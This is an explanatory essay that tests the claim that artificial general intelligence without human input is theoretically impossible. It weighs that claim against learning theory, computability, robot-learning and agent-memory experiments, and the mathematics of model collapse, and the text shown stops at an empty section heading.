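# Is artificial general intelligence without human input theoretically impossible?

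## What the claim says and what kinds of impossibility there are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform roughly the range of tasks that humans can. Some writers hold that no machine could reach this level without people. In *Why AGI Is Impossible* (June 2025), Neely and Nathan Cole ruled out "a system capable of general intelligence without human input" and called the obstacle a theoretical barrier, not a limit of present technology. Their reason is that a machine's early mistakes would spread through everything it learned afterwards.

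The claim depends on how "general intelligence", "human input" and "impossible" are defined. "Human input" could cover anything from a library of text to the choice of the machine's goal, and Neely and Cole never define it. "Impossible" can describe something that contradicts logic or something nobody has managed so far. An argument that switches senses partway through can seem to prove more than it does.

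### What counts as general intelligence

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do work that would otherwise require human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition put more weight on learning, under which an AGI should be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

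Later definitions mostly compare machines with people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They test ten abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning and the storage of new long-term memories, and weight them equally. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, but they compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. OpenAI's charter focuses instead on economically valuable work, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out.

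The choice of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper checked this claim against several families of definitions. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on a psychometric profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

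These definitions leave open where the machine's knowledge came from. Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that they care about what a system can accomplish and are neutral on how. A machine that had read every book people ever wrote could qualify. Neely and Cole include the absence of human input in their description of "true AGI", so a machine that matched any adult at any task after training on human text would not refute their claim. Their claim therefore differs from the claim that nobody can build a machine as versatile as a person.

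### Learners, hypotheses and predictions

Much of what people give a machine reaches it through learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain the basic terms using papayas. Someone tastes a number of papayas and notes the colour, softness and taste of each. These notes are the training data, a finite list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) in which x is a fruit's colour and softness and y is whether it was tasty. The learner is the procedure that takes this list and returns a rule, h : X → Y, called a hypothesis, which assigns a taste to each description. Applying the hypothesis to a papaya that nobody has tasted yet gives a prediction.

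A learner can fit past examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam and throws out only exact matches. It classifies every stored message correctly but lets all new spam through. A rule that looks for suspicious phrases may fit the stored examples equally well, so the examples alone cannot determine which rule the learner should return. A learner's inductive bias is whatever determines which hypothesis it selects when several fit the data equally well. A learner needs such a bias to go beyond memorisation, and often a person has built it in.

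### Four readings of "without human input"

People do several jobs in the papaya example. They taste the fruit, they decide that colour and softness are worth writing down, and they pick the learner. Taking "human input" away could mean taking away any of these, which gives at least four readings of the phrase:

- No human-made data. The machine learns from nothing that people wrote, labelled or demonstrated.
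- No human labour once the system runs. Nobody corrects it, restarts it or picks out its better answers.
- No human-chosen goals, rules or inductive bias. People decide neither what the machine aims at nor which hypotheses it favours.
- No outside signal at all. Everything the machine learns from, and every test it faces, comes from its own current model. Such a learning process is a closed loop.

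An outside signal is any information or test that does not come from the learner's own current model, whether or not a human supplies it. A closed loop therefore excludes signals from the world as well as from people.

An experiment with a robot arm shows how much these readings differ. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) had an arm learn to move three balls from one bin to another. It used a camera image, measurements of its joints and the position of its gripper, without demonstrations or a simulator. The learning algorithm, Dreamer, builds a model that predicts the results of the arm's actions, practises inside that model, and keeps updating it with new experience. The arm made almost no progress for about two hours, but within eight hours it was moving an average of 2.5 balls a minute, close to the pace of people controlling the same arm with a joystick.

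So the arm learned this task without human-made data, and for hours at a stretch without human labour. The loop was still open, because points depended on what happened in the physical world. The arm earned a point if the gripper closed only partway, which meant it held a ball. It earned none if the gripper closed on air, however confidently the model had predicted a successful grasp. The researchers also provided human input by setting the scores (one point for a grasp, ten for a ball dropped in the other bin, minus one for a ball dropped back where it came from) and programming the gripper to open by itself above the correct bin.

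Other robot experiments remove some of the human work but still depend on people for other parts. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), by Hu, Shi and colleagues, a second robot does the caretaker's work. Its arm holds a small humanoid by elastic ropes, detects failures and resets it. The humanoid learned to swing itself up from scratch within 15 minutes, using a reward based on force-sensor readings. But people had written the reward formula and taken its target value from the physics of a pendulum. In *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (2024), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, twelve cameras filmed a robot carrying out random commands for two to three hours. A network learned from the video alone, without human annotation, which command moves which part of the body. For useful tasks, though, people still had to supply the target motions, in some cases by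 steering the robot and recording the result.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, draw the same distinction in general terms. They argue that a system may need hardly any human labour and still take in instrument readings, failed experiments and results from proof checkers (programs that accept or reject mathematical proofs). None of these comes from the system's own model. A program that learns Go by playing against itself produces all its own games, but the rules of Go, which it cannot change, determine who wins. They also point out that a large stock of real data may correct very little if it repeats what the model already represents. So counting the human-made material in a system is a poor way to tell whether its loop is closed.

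It is hard to say which reading Neely and Cole intend. Their remedy, in which people filter what machines generate, suggests continuing human labour, but their argument that such a machine would have nothing to determine what it should aim for concerns goals. They also reject the reply that a robot with sensors could use physical reality as its check, so their claim is not limited to closed loops. It covers every machine, with or without cameras and instruments, which makes it a strong claim. Taken literally, the demand for no human-chosen rules excludes anything that people design, which would make the claim true by the definition of "artificial", whatever the facts about learning.

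### Programs, Turing machines and the halting problem

The clearest cases of impossibility come from the theory of computation. A program is a finite list of exact instructions. A learner that runs on a computer is a program, and Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz note that it usually returns another program that can perform some task.

Proving anything about all programs requires a precise account of what a machine that follows instructions can do. Alan Turing gave one in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head and either halts or continues, according to a fixed table of rules. If it continues, the symbol and the current state determine which symbol it writes,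 whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. Despite this simplicity, a Turing machine can carry out any computer algorithm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry, Turing devised these machines for work on the foundations of mathematics and used them to show that no general procedure can settle a certain class of logical questions.

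The best-known result of this kind concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is run on its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

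According to *Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998), Turing argued that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a step-by-step mechanical procedure can. Anyone who accepts this thesis can read a result about Turing machines as an absolute limit on all computing agents, however fast their chips or large their memory.

### Weaker kinds of impossibility

Most things that people call impossible are not impossible in the way that H is. Rapaport (2023) emphasizes this in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to Landgrebe and Smith, whose book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* rests on the claim that mathematics cannot model a system as complex as the brain. He distinguishes a "Logical Cannot", meaning that no suitable mathematics could exist, from an "Epistemic Cannot", meaning that nobody knows of any. He objects that Landgrebe and Smith assert the first but give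 evidence for the second.

Physical impossibility is the kind closest to logical impossibility. A perpetual motion machine, which does work for ever without a supply of energy, is not self-contradictory, but it conflicts with well-established physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith liken AGI to such a machine. Rapaport finds the comparison misleading because he thinks they are really describing something so difficult that it might as well be impossible.

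Some tasks are possible in principle but take too much computation to be practical. In the travelling salesman problem, a program can always find the shortest round trip through a number of cities by measuring every route. But 20 cities already allow about 60 million billion different round trips, and each additional city multiplies that number. Rapaport cautions that a problem that is impractical to solve in general can still have versions that people do solve.

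A barrier may also be specific to one method. Wu and colleagues tried two other well-known learning algorithms, Rainbow DQN and PPO, on the two-bin task with the same arm. Both learned only to pick up a ball and immediately drop it back into the same bin. On a four-legged robot, another algorithm, SAC, learned to roll the robot off its back but not to make it stand or walk, while Dreamer had it walking after about an hour. These failures show that those algorithms did not learn the tasks in the time they had, but they do not show that robots cannot learn such tasks from so little experience.

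The last category is things that nobody has done yet. Rapaport suspects that before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus, physicists could have argued, much as Landgrebe and Smith do, that the mathematics they lacked would never exist.

Only the logical and physical cases count as theoretical impossibility, which means that no design could succeed with any amount of resources, given stated laws of logic, mathematics or physics. The others are practical limits, which a different design, a larger budget or more time might remove. Neely and Cole claim that artificial general intelligence without human input is theoretically impossible.

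### One success against any number of failures

If artificial general intelligence without human input is theoretically impossible, then no design can achieve it, including designs that nobody has thought of. A single working design would therefore refute the claim. Even a thousand failed designs would not prove it, because the next one might work.

Neely and Cole invite readers to disprove their theory and add that each failed attempt strengthens it. Failed attempts can reasonably increase confidence in the theory if they were serious and varied, but they do not bring a proof any nearer. To prove that no program can solve the halting problem, Turing assumed that one could and derived a contradiction, which rules out every possible program. An impossibility proof for AGI would likewise have to rule out every possible system, not just the ones people have tried.

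A counterexample has to be a design that meets the claim's definition of general intelligence and does without human input in the sense the claim intends. The arm that Wu and colleagues trained shows that a machine can learn to move balls between bins without a human demonstration, but it is not a counterexample to a claim about general intelligence, because it learned only that task.

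## The case that a general learner needs humans: cascading errors, no starting point, no check

Neely and Cole base their case on what they call the Pattern Overflow Problem. They argue that the hard part of intelligence is rejecting meaningless patterns, since finding patterns is easy. People can reject them because billions of years of evolution shaped what they notice, learn and forget. A machine has no such history, so it must either rely on human judgement or accumulate meaningless patterns.

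### Too many patterns and no way to choose

Any large dataset contains patterns that arise by chance. Suppose a machine holds 1,000 unrelated series of daily measurements, such as rainfall in one town and the price of onions in another. These form 499,500 pairs. If the machine reports a link whenever a match is so close that chance would produce it in only one pair in a hundred, it will report about 5,000 links, all of them meaningless.

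Neely and Cole make a stronger claim. They say patterns exist "at every level of abstraction", so a system without constraints will find infinitely many, all equally valid, and have no way to choose among them. A bigger model would only reach that point sooner, because it can match more patterns.

Neely and Cole are right that every learner needs an inductive bias, which the no-free-lunch theorems make precise. They also claim that a machine cannot get a good bias on its own, and they try to establish this in the rest of their argument.

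### The half-seen cat

Their worked example is an animal that is only half in view. Neely and Cole ask how often the reader has seen half an animal and thought it was something else until the whole animal appeared. They then imagine a machine that sees half a cat. Suppose its camera catches the front half of the cat at one end of a sofa and, a little later, a whole cat at the other end. Their "Cascade Corruption Theorem" has five steps:

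1. Initial error: sensors are imperfect, so the machine will sooner or later misclassify something. Here it records the half-cat as a complete object that then vanished.
2. Pattern formation: the machine builds a pattern on the mistake, namely that cats can disappear in one place and reappear in another.
3. Memory persistence: the machine has perfect memory, so it keeps the teleporting cat for good.
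4. Cascade: later patterns build on this one. When a cup goes missing, the machine counts it as another case of teleportation and doesn't look behind the furniture.
5. Divergence: the machine's picture of the world moves further and further from reality.

A person might make the same first mistake but would recover from it. Neely and Cole attribute this to object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when out of sight. This expectation is so deep in human memory that people never seriously consider teleportation as an explanation. The machine has no basis for ranking one explanation above the other.

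The five steps do not amount to a "theorem", because the last does not follow from the first four. Whether errors pile up or die out depends on how often new ones arise and how often the system corrects old ones, and the steps include neither rate. The example also shows an error being corrected without forgetting. A person who mistakes half an animal for something else gets more information from the world by seeing the whole animal, and that corrects the mistake.

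Neely and Cole answer that in an infinite space of patterns, some higher-level pattern can always reconcile a contradiction. A machine that later watches the cat walk behind the sofa could conclude that cats teleport only when nobody is looking. To reject that idea, it would need a preference for ordinary explanations, and it would have to get that preference from somewhere.

### Evolution, forgetting and death

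According to Neely and Cole, evolution gave people the preference in two layers, through innate reactions and through limits on learning that make some false patterns impossible for humans to learn. Human memory then sorts what people do learn into four tiers. Patterns that matter for survival never fade, and socially important ones fade very slowly. Useful facts about the environment survive as summaries, and incidental details disappear quickly unless emotion or repetition preserves them. Evolution fixed these rates of decay, and people cannot choose to change them.

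A machine that tried to copy this arrangement would have to decide how fast each pattern should fade. Neely and Cole argue that it would have no basis for deciding, since it has no ancestors whose deaths showed which patterns were dangerous to get wrong. They call the general problem the "Bootstrap Impossibility". In their view, every remedy for bad patterns requires some good patterns to start from, and a machine with no ground truth cannot tell a correct starting assumption from a plausible hallucination. They argue that the machine would also have no basis for choosing goals, since without evolution all goals would be equally arbitrary.

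They think only evolution can provide the filter because it works through actual death. When an organism dies, the patterns that failed it cease to exist. A simulated death is "just a state change" that someone or something can undo or reinterpret, so bad patterns "find ways to persist". They add that no simulation can cover every future situation, and that a simulated physical world gives no guidance on abstract, social or ethical questions.

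### Their answers to proposed solutions

Most of the replies in Neely and Cole's paper rely on one dilemma. If designers build filters into a machine, it is "narrow AI". If they don't, it has to develop its own and faces the bootstrap problem.

They regard embodiment as the most sophisticated objection, since a robot with sensors could use physical reality as its ground truth. They answer that even perfect sensors would not be enough, because the robot would still have to build abstract ideas from what it observed. It might learn correctly that objects don't teleport and still conclude, wrongly in their view, that "consciousness is just computation". Preventing this would take filters and forgetting, and someone would have to specify what to filter and how fast to forget. The result would be a copy of human limitations, which they call "a human-like narrow intelligence".

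They argue that active learning, in which a machine chooses which observation to make next, fails because the machine would already have to know what matters. They briefly dismiss agreement among several models because models that see the same incomplete data will reach the same wrong conclusion. Limited memory would force a machine to set priorities, but it might keep "all cats are dogs" because that takes little space to store and drop object permanence because it takes a lot of computation.

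They have a second argument against simulated evolution, besides the one about death. The selection pressures in a simulation are themselves patterns that could be wrong, and a population that evolves in a badly designed world will adapt to that world. This argument is the better of the two, since it applies even if a simulated death is final.

### The argument as premises

Neely and Cole do not set out their whole argument as a single chain. A fair reconstruction, with the kind of claim each premise makes, is:

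- Premise 1 (mathematical): Any sufficiently rich body of data contains unlimited patterns, most of them meaningless.
- Premise 2 (mathematical): The data alone cannot show which patterns are meaningful, so a learner needs a filter.
- Premise 3 (empirical): Sensors are imperfect, so every learner will sometimes record something false.
- Premise 4 (empirical): A machine never forgets and builds new patterns on old ones, so without a valid filter its errors spread through everything it learns.
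- Premise 5 (mathematical): A machine cannot develop a valid filter by itself, because it would need a valid filter to recognise one.
- Premise 6 (empirical): Only evolution through real death produces valid filters, and humans have the filters that general intelligence requires.
- Premise 7 (definitional): A machine whose designers gave it such filters is narrow, not general.
- Conclusion: A machine can avoid corruption only if people go on filtering its patterns, so artificial general intelligence without human input is impossible.

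Humans enter the argument only at premise 6. Without it, the premises about patterns and filters would show at most that a learner needs a signal from outside its own data and current model, which an instrument or an experiment might provide.

Premise 6 also weakens the conclusion. Neely and Cole call pattern overflow "a logical necessity of unconstrained pattern recognition", and it may be one for a system with no constraints at all. But their conclusion covers all machines, so it also relies on a claim about which natural processes can produce a good filter. The history of life on one planet can show that evolution produced such a filter, but not that nothing else could.

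### The evidence from two systems

The theory grew out of Neely and Cole's work on a tool to shorten stored conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, without losing their meaning. The tool looked for patterns across conversations and replaced them with compact representations. When they made its pattern matching more aggressive, the system began to connect unrelated concepts with increasing confidence. They concluded that the particular model was not at fault and that any unconstrained pattern recogniser would end up doing the same.

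The observation is believable but shows much less than that. Any detector that accepts weaker matches will accept more false ones. The trouble began when they turned the setting up, which suggests that a lower setting, not an evolved instinct, had prevented it. Claude had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the tool is weak evidence about a learner without human input. The description of the setup doesn't give the number of conversations or mention a comparison with a version that could forget. The reference list entry for the logs and code reads "Repository to be provided".

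The second piece of evidence is a test on 823,000 posts from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. The system had one component that generated patterns, another that exploited them, an interface where people validated the results, and a way to feed their judgements back in. Built Simple AI, the company named on the paper, has a commercial interest in this kind of data. In *Build Copilot Alternative with Stack Overflow API*, Neely promotes the company's search service, which covers 93 gigabytes of Stack Overflow material. Neely and Cole offer technical details of the test on request and list the methodology for the human validation data as "in preparation".

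Even a very good result from this system would not establish the theory. It could show that human validation helps, but showing that it is necessary would require comparing it with other filters. Programming offers an obvious one, since a computer can run proposed code and report whether it works.

### Is perfect memory forced on a machine?

Premise 4 describes a machine that never forgets, but a program can be written to delete records, let them fade or cap the size of its memory. *FSFM* (2026), a framework for the memory of AI agents, includes selective forgetting modelled on human memory and describes forgetting as "not a bug, but a feature". Neely and Cole say nearly the same about forgetting in people.

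An experiment by Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, shows both what is right and what is wrong in the premise. They studied three agents, each of which used a language model (in most runs GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024) and a memory of past cases. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the agent retrieved similar cases and used them as examples. The researchers started every agent with 100 or 180 records and compared four rules for adding more. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly:

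| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add what matches the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, and the difference was clear on two of the three tasks. The agents tended to copy the cases they retrieved, including the mistakes, and then store the copies. This closely resembles the cascade that Neely and Cole describe. The driving agent's performance also dropped rapidly within 500 runs when the researchers added noise to its initial records.

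But the agents could recover from early mistakes. With the strictest rule, the driving agent kept improving, although its stored paths were never perfect. After roughly 2,000 runs, it overtook a variant for which Xiong and colleagues had replaced every retrieved path with the correct one. Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the hospital agent's accuracy further, from 38.89 to 42.65 per cent.

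That deletion worked because the researchers used known answers, already stored in the data sets, to decide which results were poor. When a language model decided instead, the same kind of deletion cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.67 to 53.08 per cent. Neely and Cole are therefore wrong that a machine must keep everything, but they are right that forgetting needs some standard. The experiment did not test whether a machine could find such a standard without people.

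### Does a filter make a machine narrow?

In premise 7, Neely and Cole call any machine with built-in filters "narrow", however many tasks it can do. The term normally describes a system that can do only one task or a few, such as playing chess.

Neely and Cole say that people have built-in filters, which make human intelligence possible. If filters make an intelligence narrow, then human intelligence is narrow too, and no human has ever had "general intelligence". The claim that AGI is impossible would then be about a mind with no built-in preferences. Hardly anyone is trying to build that, and most definitions of AGI use a human adult as the yardstick. If filters are compatible with general intelligence, then giving them to a machine does not make it narrow, and one side of the dilemma about architectures fails. Neely and Cole could still object that the machine's filters came from people,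 but that would be an objection about human input and would not show that the machine lacks generality.

### Did evolution have a ground truth?

According to the bootstrap argument, nothing can arrive at a valid filter without already having one. But the first organisms had no filters to inherit, and Neely and Cole themselves say that evolution later produced the human ones. Either the argument is wrong or evolution had some ground truth to work with.

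Survival gave evolution an outside check. An animal that misjudged the edge of a cliff fell, whatever its nervous system had predicted. Evolution was therefore never a closed loop, because it received an outside signal that did not come from humans. A robot with sensors would receive such a signal too. To keep the bootstrap argument, Neely and Cole would have to explain why the signal could produce filters in animals but never in machines.

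In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay on how far AI systems might learn by themselves, Steven Byrnes distinguishes between selecting ideas by new evidence from outside and selecting them by an internal sense of whether they are plausible and fit together. Byrnes's example of the first without the second is evolution by natural selection, which works only for tasks that allow an extraordinary amount of trial and error. Neely and Cole could fairly object that a robot doesn't have four billion years to learn from its falls. But they claim that learning without humans is impossible in theory, and a shortage of time is only a practical limit.

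The appeal to real death does not show that a general learner needs humans. Natural selection requires failed variants to stop leaving copies, and erasing a program achieves that as long as nobody restores it. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulated agents that evolve this way on grids whose squares may contain resources, obstacles and other agents. Each agent is controlled by a small neural network, has no goal or learning signal, and changes only through mutation. People still wrote the rules of those grids, so Neely and Cole's worry about badly designed selection pressures remains, though it would not apply to a physical robot that broke when it fell.

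People also give up false beliefs without dying. Byrnes points out that someone who realises an idea makes no sense can discard it, and that scientists in a healthy field remove discredited ideas from their textbooks. Neely and Cole can reply that evolution built the brains that do this. That would explain where the human ability came from, but it wouldn't show that death is the only possible source of such an ability.

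Evolution is weakest as a filter for the abstract ideas that Neely and Cole worry about most. Their example of an error a robot might make is believing that consciousness is just computation. It is hard to see how evolution could have protected humans from that belief, since presumably none of our ancestors died because they misunderstood consciousness. Educated people still disagree about it. So if physical reality gives a robot too little guidance on such questions, humans didn't get any more from natural selection.

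### Other versions of the no-check argument

Others have argued, without relying on pattern overflow, that a machine lacks an independent check on truth. Georgiev and Ivanov (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AGI should not be thought of as "an autonomous arbiter of truth". Their example is quantum mechanics, which makes successful predictions even though physicists still disagree about what it implies about reality. An AI system could organise the arguments and find gaps in them, but it could not determine which interpretation is correct without new evidence.

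This claim is more modest and defensible than Neely and Cole's. The limit it describes applies equally to physicists, who cannot settle the question by rereading one another's papers. Georgiev and Ivanov accept that AI systems connected to laboratory equipment can take part in discovery, and they say their argument does not rule out every more powerful future form of machine intelligence. They ask for validation by human institutions as well as experiments, but the quantum example supports only the need for evidence.

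*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, a 2026 post on a York University blog, argues that human supervision appears necessary to maintain standards of coherence, relevance and truth. It supports this with a version of the bootstrap argument taken from William Dembski's work on the "conservation of information". Suppose a treasure hunter has a probability p of finding a treasure by luck, and a good map would raise this to q. Dembski's result caps the probability of finding such a map at p/q. The probability of finding the map and then the treasure is therefore at most (p/q) × q = p, which is no better than digging at random. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the hunter has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finding the map. Looking for a guide to the maps runs into the same problem, because the hunter must first find the guide.

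So a blind search for a better way to search gains nothing on average. The post infers that a conscious agent has to supply the missing information, but the calculation doesn't show where the information must come from. The post allows that it may come from designers, training data "or other external sources". The island is such a source, because a hunter who notices freshly turned soil learns something about where to dig without a mapmaker's help.

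*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) warns that a model checking its own answers cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. It recommends human validation, which it says "creates ground truth", although a person's approval is an outside signal that may also be mistaken. The paper also wants people involved because someone has to accept responsibility when the stakes are high, and that reason would apply even to a machine that was never wrong.

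*Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (2025) starts from almost the same premise as Neely and Cole but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a model working entirely within one level of language cannot assess its own statements from outside, so its outputs can correlate with truth but cannot establish it. It proposes giving models measurable goals and letting them test their hypotheses by experiment. On this view, failed predictions can do the filtering that Neely and Cole think requires death.

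## The narrower case: a model trained only on its own output does not improve

Neely and Cole's argument covers every machine, including a robot with cameras. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, makes a narrower claim about generative models, which learn to produce text or images like those in their training data. Zenil argues that such a model cannot keep improving if it trains more and more on its own output, and that it instead gets worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. Mathematics and experiments support this claim, while Neely and Cole's theory largely lacks both. But the claim concerns closed loops, in which a model learns from its own output, so it supports their case only if removing people would leave a machine in such a loop.

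### How the claim changed

The early 2026 version argued against the "singularity", the idea that an AI could improve itself in ever faster rounds until it far surpassed humans. It describes this process with two distributions. The true distribution, P, gives the probability of each possible text or image in the real data. Qₜ is the distribution that the model of generation t produces. The next model trains on a mixture in which a share aₜ comes from outside and the rest from Qₜ.

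According to that version, if aₜ shrinks towards zero, the model loses diversity and its average output drifts away from the truth. It then argued that the singularity requires aₜ to shrink in this way, because people who believe in the singularity expect systems that need "little to no human or external intervention", and that such systems would lose their only source of correction.

The weak point is the phrase "human or external", because a system can work without people and still receive plenty of outside signal. Under the early version's own definitions, outside signal includes feedback from an environment, simulator results and approval from an independent verifier, and systems that work under fixed rules are exempt.

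In the September 2026 version, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim call two of the paper's earlier formulations too strong. They write that the outcome depends on whether anything independent of the model still reaches it, not on whether humans are involved. This narrows the broad claim about autonomous AI to a result about closed loops, which is much harder to dispute.

### The best copy of Q is Q

Generative models usually learn by imitation. Given data from a distribution Q, training looks for the distribution R that makes this quantity as small as possible:

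D(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/R(x)]

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it equals zero only when R = Q. So a perfect learner with unlimited samples from Q ends up with Q. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 30 per cent of its answers, a perfect copy will do the same, because nothing in the procedure favours the correct answer, Canberra. A model trained only on its own output therefore stays the same at best, and any copying error makes it worse.

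An outside signal changes this. Suppose each new model learns its training mixture perfectly:

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ

Subtracting P from both sides gives Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − aₜ)(Qₜ − P). Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − aₜ, so after n rounds the fraction of the original error that is left is the product

(1 − a₀)(1 − a₁)…(1 − aₙ₋₁).

With a constant share of 10 per cent, for example, about half a per cent of the error survives 50 rounds.

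If the share falls towards zero, whether the error disappears depends on the sum of all the shares. Since 1 − a is never larger than e⁻ᵃ, the product is never larger than e raised to minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero and the model converges to P. If the sum is finite and no single share is 100 per cent, the remaining shares eventually add up to less than a half. From then on, the product loses less than half its value, so some of the error remains for ever.

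Two schedules show the difference. In the first, aₜ = 1/(t+2), so the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter. The product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1).

After 99 rounds only a hundredth of the error is left, although the outside share in the last round was one per cent. In the second schedule, aₜ = 1/(t+2)², so the outside share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth. The fraction of the error left after n rounds is (n+2)/(2n+2), which is 0.505 after 99 rounds and never falls below a half. The first model therefore converges to the truth while the second keeps half of its original error, even though the outside share tends to zero in both.

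The first schedule is also quite natural. A lab would follow it by starting with one batch of synthetic data, then each round replacing everything in the pile with the latest model's output and adding one batch of real data. So when the learner copies perfectly, a share of real data that shrinks toward zero is not enough to cause collapse.

Real learners make errors, and the early version's argument is stronger for them. If each round adds a random error of constant size, then under the first schedule the variance of the accumulated error after n rounds is about n/3 times the variance from a single round, so it grows without limit. It also grows without limit under any other schedule in which the share tends to zero. The early version's condition for drift is therefore right if the learning errors stay the same size, but wrong if they shrink fast enough, for instance because each generation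 trains on a larger sample.

### What a finite sample loses

Even a learner that copies its data exactly has to work from a finite sample. For example, someone might draw N marbles with replacement from a bag of coloured marbles, fill a new bag in the proportions drawn, and repeat the process with the new bag. If N is ten, a colour that makes up a tenth of the first bag has about a 35 per cent chance of being absent from the second, and once it is absent it can never come back.

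We can measure diversity as the probability that two random draws differ in colour. If colour i has probability pᵢ, this is H = 1 − Σpᵢ². Sampling leaves each colour's expected proportion unchanged but adds a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, which raises the expected value of Σpᵢ² by H/N. The expected diversity of the next bag is therefore H(1 − 1/N), an average loss of a fraction 1/N per generation. Eventually only one colour is left. Because expected proportions don't change, the chance that a particular colour is the one left equals its share of the original bag.

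The loss is certain but can be very slow. With N = 1,000 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 693 generations, and with a million samples, after about 693,000. In the best-known experiment, language models deteriorated within ten generations, so sampling alone can hardly be the reason.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported that experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model was then given the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generated the next 64 for each. Its output became the training data for the next model, and so on for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times.

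The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random tenth of the original data, performance declined only slightly. In one example of the degradation, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a muddled passage about church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

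Shumailov and colleagues attribute the decline to three sources: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training procedures. The last two explain why the decline was so much faster than in the marble calculation. The method of generating text probably also contributed, because it favoured likely continuations instead of sampling faithfully from the model's distribution.

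The experiment was a harsh test because it discarded most or all of the earlier data at each generation, but many people took the result as a warning about training on synthetic data in general. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this design with keeping all the data. They trained sequences of small language models, with between 9 and 125 million parameters, on very simple children's stories, and either replaced the previous data with each model's stories or added the stories to it.

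Replacing the data made language models of every size tested worse with each generation. Accumulating it left their error on held-out stories the same or lower. The larger amount of data explained only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. Models that generate the shapes of molecules behaved much like the language models. But the error of image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still rose slowly, and the faces they generated gradually lost details such as glasses.

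The mathematics of a simple linear model explains the pattern. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, round i adds error proportional to 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error added in the first round. If each round replaces the data with an ever larger synthetic set, round i adds error proportional to 1/i, and the total grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

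Two features of this experiment matter for the wider question. In the accumulating arm nobody added any new real data, so the original stories shrank to a half, a third and then a quarter of the pile, and the language models still did not collapse. And the "real" stories were not human writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. They kept the small models stable because they came from outside those models, and it made no difference that another machine had produced them. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned from people, of course, so this does not show that human data was unnecessary further back.)

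A bounded error is still not an improvement. Keeping the original data preserves what the first model could have learned from it, but the accumulating arm gives later models no new information about the true distribution.

### How much outside data is enough?

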